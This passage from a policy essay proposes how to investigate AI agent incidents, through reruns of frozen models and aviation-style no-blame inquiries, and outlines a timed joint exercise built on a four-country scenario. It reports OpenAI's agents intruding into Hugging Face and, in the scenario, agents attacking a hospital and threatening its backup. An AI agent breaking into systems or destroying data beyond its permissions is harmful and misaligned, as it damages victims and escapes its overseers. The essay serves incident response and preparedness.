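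Logs record what an agent did, but to find out why, investigators have to run the same model again, with the same tools and instructions. The firm must therefore keep a frozen copy of the model and of the test environment. Models do not always behave the same way twice, so a few runs may not be enough. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

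n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p)

Investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, and at that rate they would need about 70,000. They would need far fewer if they recreated the faulty network connection, but they would still need the firm's computing power rather than an ordinary customer account.

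Independent investigators choose the questions to ask and the dates to examine. OpenAI asked the outside team that examined the Hugging Face break-in to look at only one week. An investigator will need the firm's engineers to interpret its systems, and Annex 13 admits such engineers as advisers without letting them write the conclusions. The choice of lead country is less obvious. An aircraft crashes in one place, but in the four-country case the model comes from A, the machines are in B and C, and the damage is in D. The convener could appoint a lead investigator from a fifth country, and each of the four could send a representative.

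Finally, the findings have to reach the firm's rivals, whose systems may have the same fault. Irregular's faulty tests affected four laboratories. A public body could send all developers a short bulletin within three days, describing the fault and how to check for it but not the model's design. Firms would then not have to exchange secrets directly with rivals, a practice that might also breach competition law. In aviation, an authority that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to reply with what it has done or why it will do nothing. Under a similar rule, Britain's departments would at least have had to explain in writing their inaction after Cygnus.

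Victims may object that a no-blame inquiry lets the firm escape responsibility. Air passengers can claim compensation under a separate treaty, but D's hospital would have to sue. Investigators should therefore publish the facts, which the hospital can use in court, and protect only what individual employees tell them.

### A first joint exercise

The four-country case could serve as the script. The participants should be the people who would be on duty in a real emergency: the firm's on-call engineers and a lawyer, the providers' night staff, the hospital's IT staff, and the cyber teams and incident officers of all four governments. The convener also takes part, with an adviser from an AI safety institute. Everyone works from their usual desk and uses only the contact details they already have, and an observer at each site records the times.

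The organisers rent accounts in B and C and run harmless programs that send marked traffic to a dummy hospital server, so that a provider has to suspend a real account. They don't need an AI agent. Every message carries the word "exercise", and the governments tell their militaries and neighbours beforehand, so nobody mistakes the traffic for an attack.

The exercise starts at hour 20, when the hospital notices the problem. The victim should get the first sign because that is what happened in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' intrusion only after someone had notified the FBI.

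| Hour | Injected event | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hospital staff cannot open patient records; the traffic comes from B and C | By hour 22, the hospital has disconnected its backup and D has decided to seek help abroad |
| 22 | A newspaper in D reports an attack by A | By hour 24, the cyber teams in A, B and C have all acknowledged D's warning |
| 24 | The firm's lawyer wants to delay; A's police ask B to keep the machines running; C's usual contact is on holiday | By hour 30, A has named the firm and the convener has a written list of who will suspend which accounts |
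| 30 | C's provider reports success, but one account is still sending traffic | By hour 34, someone has noticed and the provider has suspended it |
| 34 | The firm asks to resume its tests | By hour 40, it has not resumed, and an outside investigator has confirmed that the firm, both providers and the hospital have saved their logs |

The time limits allow 2 hours to decide, 2 to notify, 6 to agree and 4 to act, so the response should end at

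20 + 2 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 34 hours

That leaves 14 hours before the agents would have destroyed the backup. Reaching agreement in six hours depends on the promises B and C made in advance. Without those promises, the exercise would probably fail at this point, which would be a good argument for making them.

A single result means little, because a group that meets each of the four limits nine times out of ten will meet all four only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. The organisers should therefore publish the time for each stage and repeat the exercise within six months, without telling the players the date. The firm can test its own detection separately by planting a false trace in its logs and timing how long its staff take to find it.

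If the pandemic exercises are a guide, the first joint exercise will identify the right faults, but most of them will remain when a real emergency comes. The first sign would come about a month after the exercise, when a listed fault such as "C's provider has no night contact" still had no person responsible, budget or deadline, and the provider still did not answer calls at night.
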